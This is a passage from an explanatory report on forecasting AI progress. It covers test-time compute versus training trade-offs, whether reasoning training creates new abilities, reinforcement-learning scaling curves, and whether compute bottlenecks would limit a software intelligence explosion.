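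| Step-by-step prompts, school mathematics | up to 10x | about 9x | about 1 |
| AlphaCode, 1,000 times more attempts | 1,000x | over 100x | under 1.5 |
| Verifier, school mathematics | 200x | over 26x | under 1.7 |
| LATS, programming | about 80x | over 10x | under 1.9 |
| Extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10x to 20x | about 3x | about 2 to 2.6 |

Most of these rates are, or could be, worse than the one for Hex. They also come from tasks where the techniques worked well, so they shouldn't be used for language models in general. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that 4 OOMs of test-time compute might replace about 3 OOMs of pretraining looks optimistic compared with extended thinking, where 4 OOMs would replace 1.5 to 2. It would also require the same rate to hold over a much larger range than anyone has measured.

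AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, shows how the choice between training a larger model and making more attempts depends on how much the model will be used. Its 300-million-parameter model, with a million attempts per problem, beat its 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand attempts. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. Each attempt by the small model used about one-thirtieth of the compute, so its million attempts took about 33 times as much compute as the large model's thousand.

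The small model takes about 6.5 × 10²² fewer FLOP to train, but if each attempt is 500 tokens long, it uses about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ more FLOP on each problem. This extra compute cancels the training saving after roughly 235,000 problems. The small model would therefore be the better choice for a researcher with a few hard problems, but not for a company with millions of users.

How much a model gains from using more tokens also depends on the model and the scaffold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 50 million tokens for computer-security tasks. Both older and newer models succeeded more often with larger budgets, but newer ones could make use of more tokens. In METR's test of Claude Code, a fourfold increase in the token budget barely changed the time horizon of Opus 4.5. On ARC-AGI-3, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the standard harness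 but less than 1 point in the one with better memory.

### Why the gains don't multiply

Suppose a developer combines step-by-step reasoning (a gain of 9 in mathematics), a verifier (26) and a calculator with other tools (20). Multiplying these gains gives 4,680, equivalent to training the model with 4,680 times more compute. The true gain is almost certainly much smaller, because the techniques fix some of the same mistakes. If a calculator has already prevented an arithmetic error, the verifier has no error to catch.

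Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains would fall well short of the product of the individual gains, but few studies had measured techniques both separately and together. In one small example, AlphaCode's developers added six improvements one after another to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six additions slightly reduced it. One of these was clustering, which groups similar programs to avoid submitting near-duplicates and lowered the share from 12.4% to 12.2%.

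The same technique can also help much more on some tasks than on others. Minerva, a version of PaLM, had extra training on scientific papers and could take a majority vote among its answers. The survey estimated the gains with the same rough formula as before.

| Test | Extra training alone | Extra training and majority vote | Factor added by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
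| School mathematics | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Science and mathematics multiple choice | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |

The survey itself calls some of these estimates implausibly high, as can happen when more pretraining does little for a test.

Developers also build successful techniques into later models. People once had to ask a model to reason step by step, but reasoning models learn to do it in training, so that prompt should add much less. The same may happen to scaffolds that coordinate several copies of a model. In an August 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Denain predicted that developers would train models to work together instead of relying on elaborate prompts to coordinate them.

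This makes the 2023 gains a poor guide to what the same techniques would add now. One commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that reinforcement learning has already brought out much of the ability that was easy to reach in GPT-4's time. A forecaster who starts from a current reasoning model's score and adds a ninefold gain for step-by-step prompting would count much of the same improvement twice.

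## Why the next gains from unhobbling are hard to forecast

Forecasters know roughly how much step-by-step prompting, tools and reasoning training improved past models, but those gains are little help in predicting how much the next technique will add or when it will arrive.

### No unit and no steady trend

Unhobbling gains are hard to forecast partly because researchers have no agreed unit for measuring them. Researchers can convert a gain into a multiple of training compute, but the result depends heavily on the test. Majority voting, for example, improved Minerva's scores by very different amounts on different tests. Forecasters therefore have no accepted yearly figures from which to project a trend.

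Gains also come in steps. Nobody could have predicted from earlier scores when reasoning models would bring a jump or how large it would be. Too few techniques have mattered this much for forecasters to estimate how often they appear.

Some techniques do nothing until the base model is good enough. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed step-by-step prompting among the methods that helped only large models. A researcher who had tried it on a small model might have concluded it was useless.

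*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar threshold in reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned a model on single algebra problems, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five linked problems. The model didn't improve, although it already had each separate skill. When they added some two-part problems to the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains.

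A model's unused ability is the hardest thing to estimate in advance. A low score may mean that the model can't do a task, or that nobody has found the right way to set it up. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and it fixed about 33% of them. The best public scaffold known to use the same model fixed 62%. Nobody could have inferred the 29-point difference from the first score alone.

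### Does reasoning training unlock abilities or create them?

Researchers can get some idea of a model's unused ability by letting it try each problem many times. They call the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts "pass@k". If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent tries.

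Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base models with versions given reasoning training (often called RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards"). The trained versions did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts.

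With so many tries, a model might reach correct answers through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On a school mathematics test, the base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. The base model also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained version wrote. The researchers concluded that current reasoning training makes good solutions more likely but doesn't teach new ways of reasoning.

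If Yue and colleagues are right, reasoning training has a ceiling, and developers can estimate it in advance from the base model's score over many attempts. In their experiments, single-try accuracy after training was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256 (the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts), so there was still plenty of room to improve. Developers would need other methods to exceed the ceiling. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model worked, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds search and tools.

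Other researchers have found that training can move the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reported that prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve. In their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues saw the range both widen and narrow. On most mathematics tests, training raised single-try accuracy but reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely managed, one model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the result on a programming test.

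*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline to too much training on problems the model can already solve. Developers often sample eight attempts per problem during training. If one of the eight is correct, the model's chance of success on a single try is roughly 1/8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 tries is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise the second figure, but it makes the model's solutions less varied, so the model stops solving other problems that it used to solve occasionally.

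Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average single-try accuracy on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Even in ordinary training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times.

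This is good evidence that the overall decline can hide real gains, but weaker evidence of new abilities, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try would still fail all 256 tries about 77% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified model of training, that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

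They also compared how a model approached 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of the trained model's responses used an approach that the base model hadn't tried, but the base model had made only 16 attempts at each question and might have used those approaches if given more.

The difference between unlocking and teaching may matter less than it seems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving existing skills can bring long problems within reach. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve it about once in 70,000 tries. At 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13. The model can now solve a problem that was practically impossible for it before, without having learned a new kind of step.

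Whether this happens seems to depend on the practice problems. In a controlled experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains in pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were difficult but not out of reach. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that practice on pairs of linked problems also helped with chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69% of these right, compared with 40% after ordinary reasoning training. But *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the unlocking side, at least for arithmetic, concluding that training changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of errors.

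If reasoning training can create abilities, the base model's pass@k does not limit what training can achieve, and forecasters lose their best advance measure of unused ability. The experiments suggest that the limit holds for ordinary training on a fixed set of problems, but that models can exceed it when developers choose the problems well. However, most of the experiments used small open models and mathematics, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model beyond its base model's abilities. Pass@k is therefore useful for estimating how much the next round of training might add, but not for predicting where progress will stop.

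### Forecasting the gains directly

Two forecasters, Eli and Joel, tried to estimate how quickly post-training gains grow, as part of SaferAI's work on AI risk. They extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues to look for a trend over time. They called the results "very rough estimates", admitted to a lot of guesswork, and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They particularly wanted experiments on how well techniques combine, and on dangerous capabilities rather than an average task.

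Pimpale and colleagues avoided the problem of measuring each technique by forecasting the scores of whole agents, in three steps:

1. They fitted a straight line to the release dates of leading models and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the relationship between a model's rating and its score on a test.
3. They extended the line to a future date, which gave a rating, and used the curve to turn that into a score.

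When tested on older data, a forecast based on release dates had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for one based only on training compute. Release dates may work well because they reflect better algorithms as well as more compute. But the data covered only 38 models, and some of the test periods lasted just two months.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicts that in January 2026, agents with a simple scaffold will score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best public agents will score 87%. It predicts that the best agents will reach 90% around March 2026, and agents with the simple scaffold in January 2028, so the scaffold alone makes a difference of almost two years. On Cybench, a computer-security test, the two forecasts are closer, at 55% and 66%, probably because developers had put less effort into scaffolds for it.

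The 87% forecast is hard to check fairly because the benchmark turned out to be faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that fixed every bug correctly could score as little as 84%. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that a perfect score was possible. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise scores without any improvement in programming. The 54% forecast applied only to Pimpale and colleagues' own scaffold, so scores from other scaffolds can't test it directly.

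They were much less certain about RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, on which they expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They also warned that progress might be faster than they expected, because their data came almost entirely from models without reasoning training. Any forecast that extends an existing trend has this weakness, because it can't include a technique that nobody has used yet.

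### When progress becomes a matter of spending

A technique becomes more predictable once its gains depend mainly on how much compute developers spend on it. Reasoning training has partly reached this stage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) to study how its results improve with compute. They fitted this formula:

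R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems kept out of the training data, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The other terms describe the curve:

- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived.
- B determines how steeply the curve rises.

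For example, suppose a model's success rate starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and makes half of its gain in the first 2,000 GPU-hours. If B is 1, the success rate will be 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 53% after 10,000 and 59% after 100,000. The final tenfold increase in compute adds only about 6 points.

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model and extending the curve to 100,000. The actual results followed the curve closely. They did the same for a larger model, extrapolating from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Both forecasts succeeded, but they covered only two- to threefold increases in compute, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered an increase of about 10,000 times.

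The formula also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and its constants depend on the training method. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover these experiments, reports that a larger base model matched a smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

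Cheng and colleagues tested similar forecasts at nearly twice the compute used to fit them. The forecasts were reliable in mathematics but less so in programming and planning. They also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two curves were often almost identical over the range used for fitting. Beyond that range, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler curve, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. A forecaster with only the early results could not have known which would happen.

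AI companies report similar trends. According to Fortune (2026), Meta claimed "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning when it released its Muse Spark model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes "long, log-linear performance improvement", which means a steady gain for each tenfold increase in compute. But the steady gains Meta shows are on its training data, so they are evidence of stable training and much weaker evidence that a forecaster could predict results on new problems.

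Once a technique has a reliable scaling curve, forecasters no longer have to guess what researchers will invent. They still have to estimate how much compute a developer will use, which depends on the same chips, buildings and contracts as any other training. Companies can now budget for reasoning training, which in 2023 was an idea whose value outsiders couldn't have estimated. The next technique may become predictable in the same way, but forecasters can't fit a curve to it until someone has found it and begun to scale it up.

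### How far reinforcement learning can scale

Even predictable gains can require a lot of compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that reinforcement learning takes far more additional compute than other methods for the same improvement. The evidence is mainly OpenAI's charts of how o1, the company's first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more test-time compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

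The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the line for test-time compute, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. By Ord's estimate, 10,000 times more reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as 100 times more test-time compute. A later chart for o1 and o3 fits this, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

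Ord estimates that roughly matching the gain from each hundredfold increase in pretraining between GPT generations would take 1,000 times more test-time compute, which implies a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

Early gains took little extra compute only because developers had been doing so little reinforcement learning. Increasing it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises total training compute by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before further increases became too expensive.

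The millionfold figure is very uncertain because it is the product of several rough estimates. Jones's result for the board game Hex implies that about 250 times more test-time compute, not 1,000 times more, can replace 100 times more training. Ord's method would then give about 63,000 times more reinforcement learning, rather than a million. Even that increase would take nearly seven years if compute grew 5x a year, so his main point still holds.

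His assumption that the slope will stay the same is easier to dispute. The estimate comes largely from one company's results on one kind of mathematics problem, and OpenAI removed the absolute amounts of compute from the original charts. Khatri and colleagues found that better methods can raise the ceiling or reach it with less compute. Some readers also pointed out that people had expected training data to run out years ago, but developers found ways to delay it. These are reasons to expect improvement, but they don't show that developers can avoid the steep rise in cost. The strong results of GPT-6 Astra don't settle the matter either, since OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning it used.

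### Aschenbrenner's list in late 2026

In 2024 Aschenbrenner named several things that models would need before they could work like a remote colleague. His forecast runs to the end of 2027, so this assessment is provisional.

| What models lacked in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | OpenAI's products keep earlier reasoning and shorten long histories | Partial |
| Computer use | Agents search the web, edit files and run programs | Large |
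| Long thinking | Models benefit from budgets of up to 50 million tokens on security tasks | Very large |
| Long projects | METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours | Large, but far short of weeks |
| Knowledge of the workplace | Models can read over a million tokens of documents | Unclear |

His clearest success was predicting that models would think for longer, and they now go far beyond the earlier limit of a few hundred tokens. But his comparison of millions of tokens to several months of human work now looks much too generous. Models can use tens of millions of tokens, yet nobody has shown that they can reliably do months of work alone.

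METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a 16-hour time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a 50% success rate, but METR's tasks are too short to measure horizons much longer than that. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims to have an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

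Memory and workplace knowledge are harder to score. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that keeping earlier reasoning helps a great deal within one game. But a human colleague also remembers last month's decisions and learns how the company works, and a puzzle game doesn't test either ability. A user can put the company's documents in a long context, but the model still has to find and apply the right ones.

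Sceptics expected the gap between chatbots and dependable agents to last much longer. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy put artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) about ten years off. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, goes further and calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, no amount of unhobbling will get language models to that level.

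Some recent evidence supports their caution. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents unpublished research questions from two projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

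Agents can now do a day or more of well-defined technical work, so anyone who expected them to remain little better than chatbots was wrong. Sceptics still have a good case on open-ended work and on jobs that depend on months of experience. Aschenbrenner correctly identified the missing abilities developers would work on, but he gave no separate date or expected gain for each, so his list gave forecasters no way to predict how much each improvement would add.

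## How a shortage of one factor limits the others

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, and reasoning training works only on a capable base model, which takes a lot of compute to train. A shortage of chips could therefore slow all three factors. Forecasts of effective compute leave this out, because they multiply the growth of compute by the growth of algorithmic efficiency and treat each as if it would continue without the other. Economists have tried to estimate how much a shortage would slow progress, and whether AI systems that do research could make up for the missing chips.

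### Experiments, base models and shared chips

Developers have to test a new training method at large scale before they can rely on it. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Anson Ho of Epoch AI). If a convincing test takes 1% of the compute of a final training run, a laboratory that tests 100 ideas uses as much compute on tests as on the final run. If the next final run is five times larger and a test still has to be 1% of it, each test also takes five times as much compute.

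Some ideas are useless until models are large enough. Ho thinks training a model as small as GPT-2 on human ratings, or to reason, would probably have been a waste of time. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. In eight attempts, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success, while a model that solves it once in 10,000 tries has a chance under 0.1%. Forethought cites several studies in which small models' scores levelled off during reasoning training, far below those of larger models. But nobody has measured this dependence on scale as cleanly as for pretraining.

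Long reasoning leaves fewer chips for training. A model that writes ten times as many tokens per answer needs roughly ten times as much compute to serve the same number of answers. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and cannot meet customer demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion of this on serving paying customers, at most $0.64 billion on free access, and at least $5.93 billion, or about two thirds, on training, research and its own use of Claude.

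That last item is growing quickly across the industry. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI hasn't published the current figure, so outsiders can't tell how much compute running these models takes away from experiments.

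Denain and Wu found that final training runs take a minority of research compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. They also tested whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by learning from the leaders, in which case final runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, but only if its video models are included, and their training compute is very uncertain. Without them, its share falls to about 12%, close to OpenAI's. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit the prediction.

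MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did on research compute and could study stronger existing models, yet they put most of their money into work other than final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that copying can't replace a company's own experiments, though three companies are too few to settle the question. Even a laboratory that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival moved further ahead.

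### A formula for replacing compute with labour

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common choice is:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is compute for research, and L is research labour, which can come from people or AI systems. The weight a sets how much each input matters at the start. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, like cars and drivers, and a shortage of either limits output. If ρ is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

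Suppose K and L both start at 1, a is 0.5, and AI systems multiply research labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. With ρ = −1, the calculation takes two steps:

1. The sum inside the brackets is 0.5/1 + 0.5/100 = 0.505.
2. Raising this to the power of −1 gives 1/0.505, or about 2.

A hundred times more labour therefore only doubles output. Other values of ρ give very different results.

| ρ | Output with 100x labour | Output with 10,000x labour | Output with unlimited labour |
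|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| −0.25 | 5x | 11x | 16x |
| approaching 0 | 10x | 100x | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 30x | 2,550x | unlimited |

Any negative ρ implies a ceiling, but the ceiling also depends on a and can be high. With a = 0.5, a 1% increase in either input initially raises output by about 0.5%. If good researchers are now the main shortage, a might be only 0.1, which would raise the ceiling for ρ = −1 from 2x to 10x. Someone who believes that compute is a bottleneck can still expect automation to speed up research a great deal at first.

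### What the laboratories' spending implies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied the choices of four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) to try to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. They assumed that each laboratory buys the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants to do. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. If a laboratory responds by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

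Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in compute per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. In the formula above, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so a σ above 1 means substitutes and a σ below 1 means complements. Using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, one per laboratory per year, they found a σ of 2.58. At a = 0.5, multiplying labour by 100 would then raise output about 35-fold.

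Whitfill and Wu then changed what counts as an input. If researchers have to test ideas close to the scale of the best current models, the number of such experiments matters more than raw compute. They measured this number as research compute divided by the compute used to train a leading model. Because leading models have grown quickly, the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each FLOP has become cheaper. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

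The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and they are also weak. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs that year.

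The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but any change over time could bias both estimates. The problem is worst for near-frontier experiments, because their number never changes if the ratio is fixed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong. Their more optimistic estimate is also uncertain, falling to 1.49 if the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 indicates complements, although 0.89 is too close to 1 to be sure.

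It would be more convincing to run an experiment in which a laboratory gives some teams more compute and others more researchers, then compares their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. They propose a cheaper survey that asks research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Could AI researchers speed up progress without more chips?

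The dispute is about what happens if AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. They might find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and those would find even better algorithms. If progress keeps accelerating without more hardware, forecasters call it a "software intelligence explosion".

Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 survey of unhobbling techniques, thinks compute need not prevent an intelligence explosion. The case for an explosion depends partly on the returns to research, r, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, efficiency grows faster than the effort needed to improve it.

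For example, suppose r is 1.2 and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of total effort multiplies efficiency by 2.3. The next doubling needs twice as much work, but there are 2.3 times as many researchers to do it, so it takes only 87% as long, and each later doubling is faster still. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and the acceleration dies out.

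Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1, according to Ho. Daniel Eth and Davidson point out that these estimates assume algorithmic efficiency grows only 3x a year, which they consider conservative. Ho's best guess of 10x would make r several times larger. But this calculation attributes efficiency gains to research effort, so it gives researchers too much credit if many of the gains came from growing compute.

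Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Davidson answers that better researchers can get more out of a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and Wu describe how researchers might do this by choosing more promising ideas, designing experiments more carefully, and learning more from small tests. If they could reliably predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest model, they could run a thousand of these with the compute needed for one full-sized experiment.

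This argument is plausible, but if AI researchers get better at choosing experiments only up to a point, they will eventually run short of compute. Whitfill and Wu show that when labour and compute are complements, an explosion can happen only if new ideas get so much easier to find as algorithms improve that even a constant number of human researchers could cause one. They consider this fairly implausible. Davidson and Houlden's model of an explosion also includes limits, such as a maximum efficiency for software and diminishing returns to researchers who work in parallel.

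### The argument from scale-dependent gains

A different objection concerns the final training run. If most efficiency gains grow with training compute, as the experiments on LSTMs and transformers suggest, better algorithms on a fixed number of chips may soon stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple formulas, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

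C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Increasing A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000 under either formula. Increasing A to 1,000 then raises C to 100,000 under the first formula but leaves it at 10,000 under the second, because the developer doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms. The second formula is an extreme case, chosen to show how a compute shortage could stop progress completely.

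Ho suggests that AI researchers might get round this limit by finding methods that help a lot at existing scales, or by improving training data and practice problems, which may depend less on compute. He suspects such methods are hard to find, since otherwise people would probably have found them already. But the fact that nobody has found them isn't very strong evidence, because laboratories have had little reason to look. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, developers who expect much more compute every year will favour methods that work best with more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to search for methods that work well in small runs.

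Forethought shows why scale-dependence doesn't settle the dispute. It estimates from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the progress at constant compute came from the switch to transformers. If the future resembles the past, this is a reason to expect less from automated research on fixed chips.

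However, an intelligence explosion that began at 10³² FLOP might have access to new kinds of methods that nobody could detect or use at 10²⁷ FLOP. If so, the amount of compute available when AI research is automated matters a great deal, even if it then stops growing. Such methods could help an explosion start, but nobody can estimate how many there are.

Ho leaned against an explosion because he expected strong compute bottlenecks. He put the chance of something as dramatic as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

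### A million researchers still have to divide the work

Even with enough compute, AI researchers may not be able to use it all at once. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams making the same discovery contribute little more than one. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide a project into different tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

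Some steps also have to happen in order. If a researcher needs the result of one month-long experiment to design the next, ten such experiments take ten months. A million more researchers can start other projects, but they can't shorten this one unless they find a faster way to run each experiment. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to design, install and test each improvement.

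Standard models leave this out. They allow for diminishing returns, but assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by a constant proportion, however many there already are. Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can work together usefully, which rises as methods of coordination improve. The outcome then depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result still holds.
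- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology improves, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Copies of an AI model have the advantage of being able to start with identical knowledge and share complete records of their work. But they also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. His argument doesn't apply to making each AI researcher better, which could speed up research without adding more researchers.

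Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI's contribution to research is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests on one scale. Their calculation follows one extra point of capability through three steps:

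1. A model that scores one point higher raises research effort by some percentage, x.
2. Extra research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by about the same percentage. This assumes a return to research of 1, because both have grown about 3x a year.
3. A small rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index for each 1%.

The loop sustains itself only if the original point leads to at least one more. For that, x must be at least about 15%, since 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

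Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive in 2026. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the evidence for any benefit was inconclusive. This implies that each point raises productivity by about 9%, which leads to only about 0.6 of another point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback even weaker.

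However, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year. If it grows 10x a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still grows 3x, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would exceed it. But laboratories now use far more compute to run AI programmers, so research effort may be growing faster than 3x, which would raise the threshold. The estimate helps show what laboratories should measure, but it can't show with much confidence that an acceleration hasn't begun.

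A test by METR gives more direct evidence of weak feedback. Human contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found some gains more cheaply, but their progress largely stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars, apparently because they had used up the easy improvements. But AI systems are getting better at choosing what to try. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

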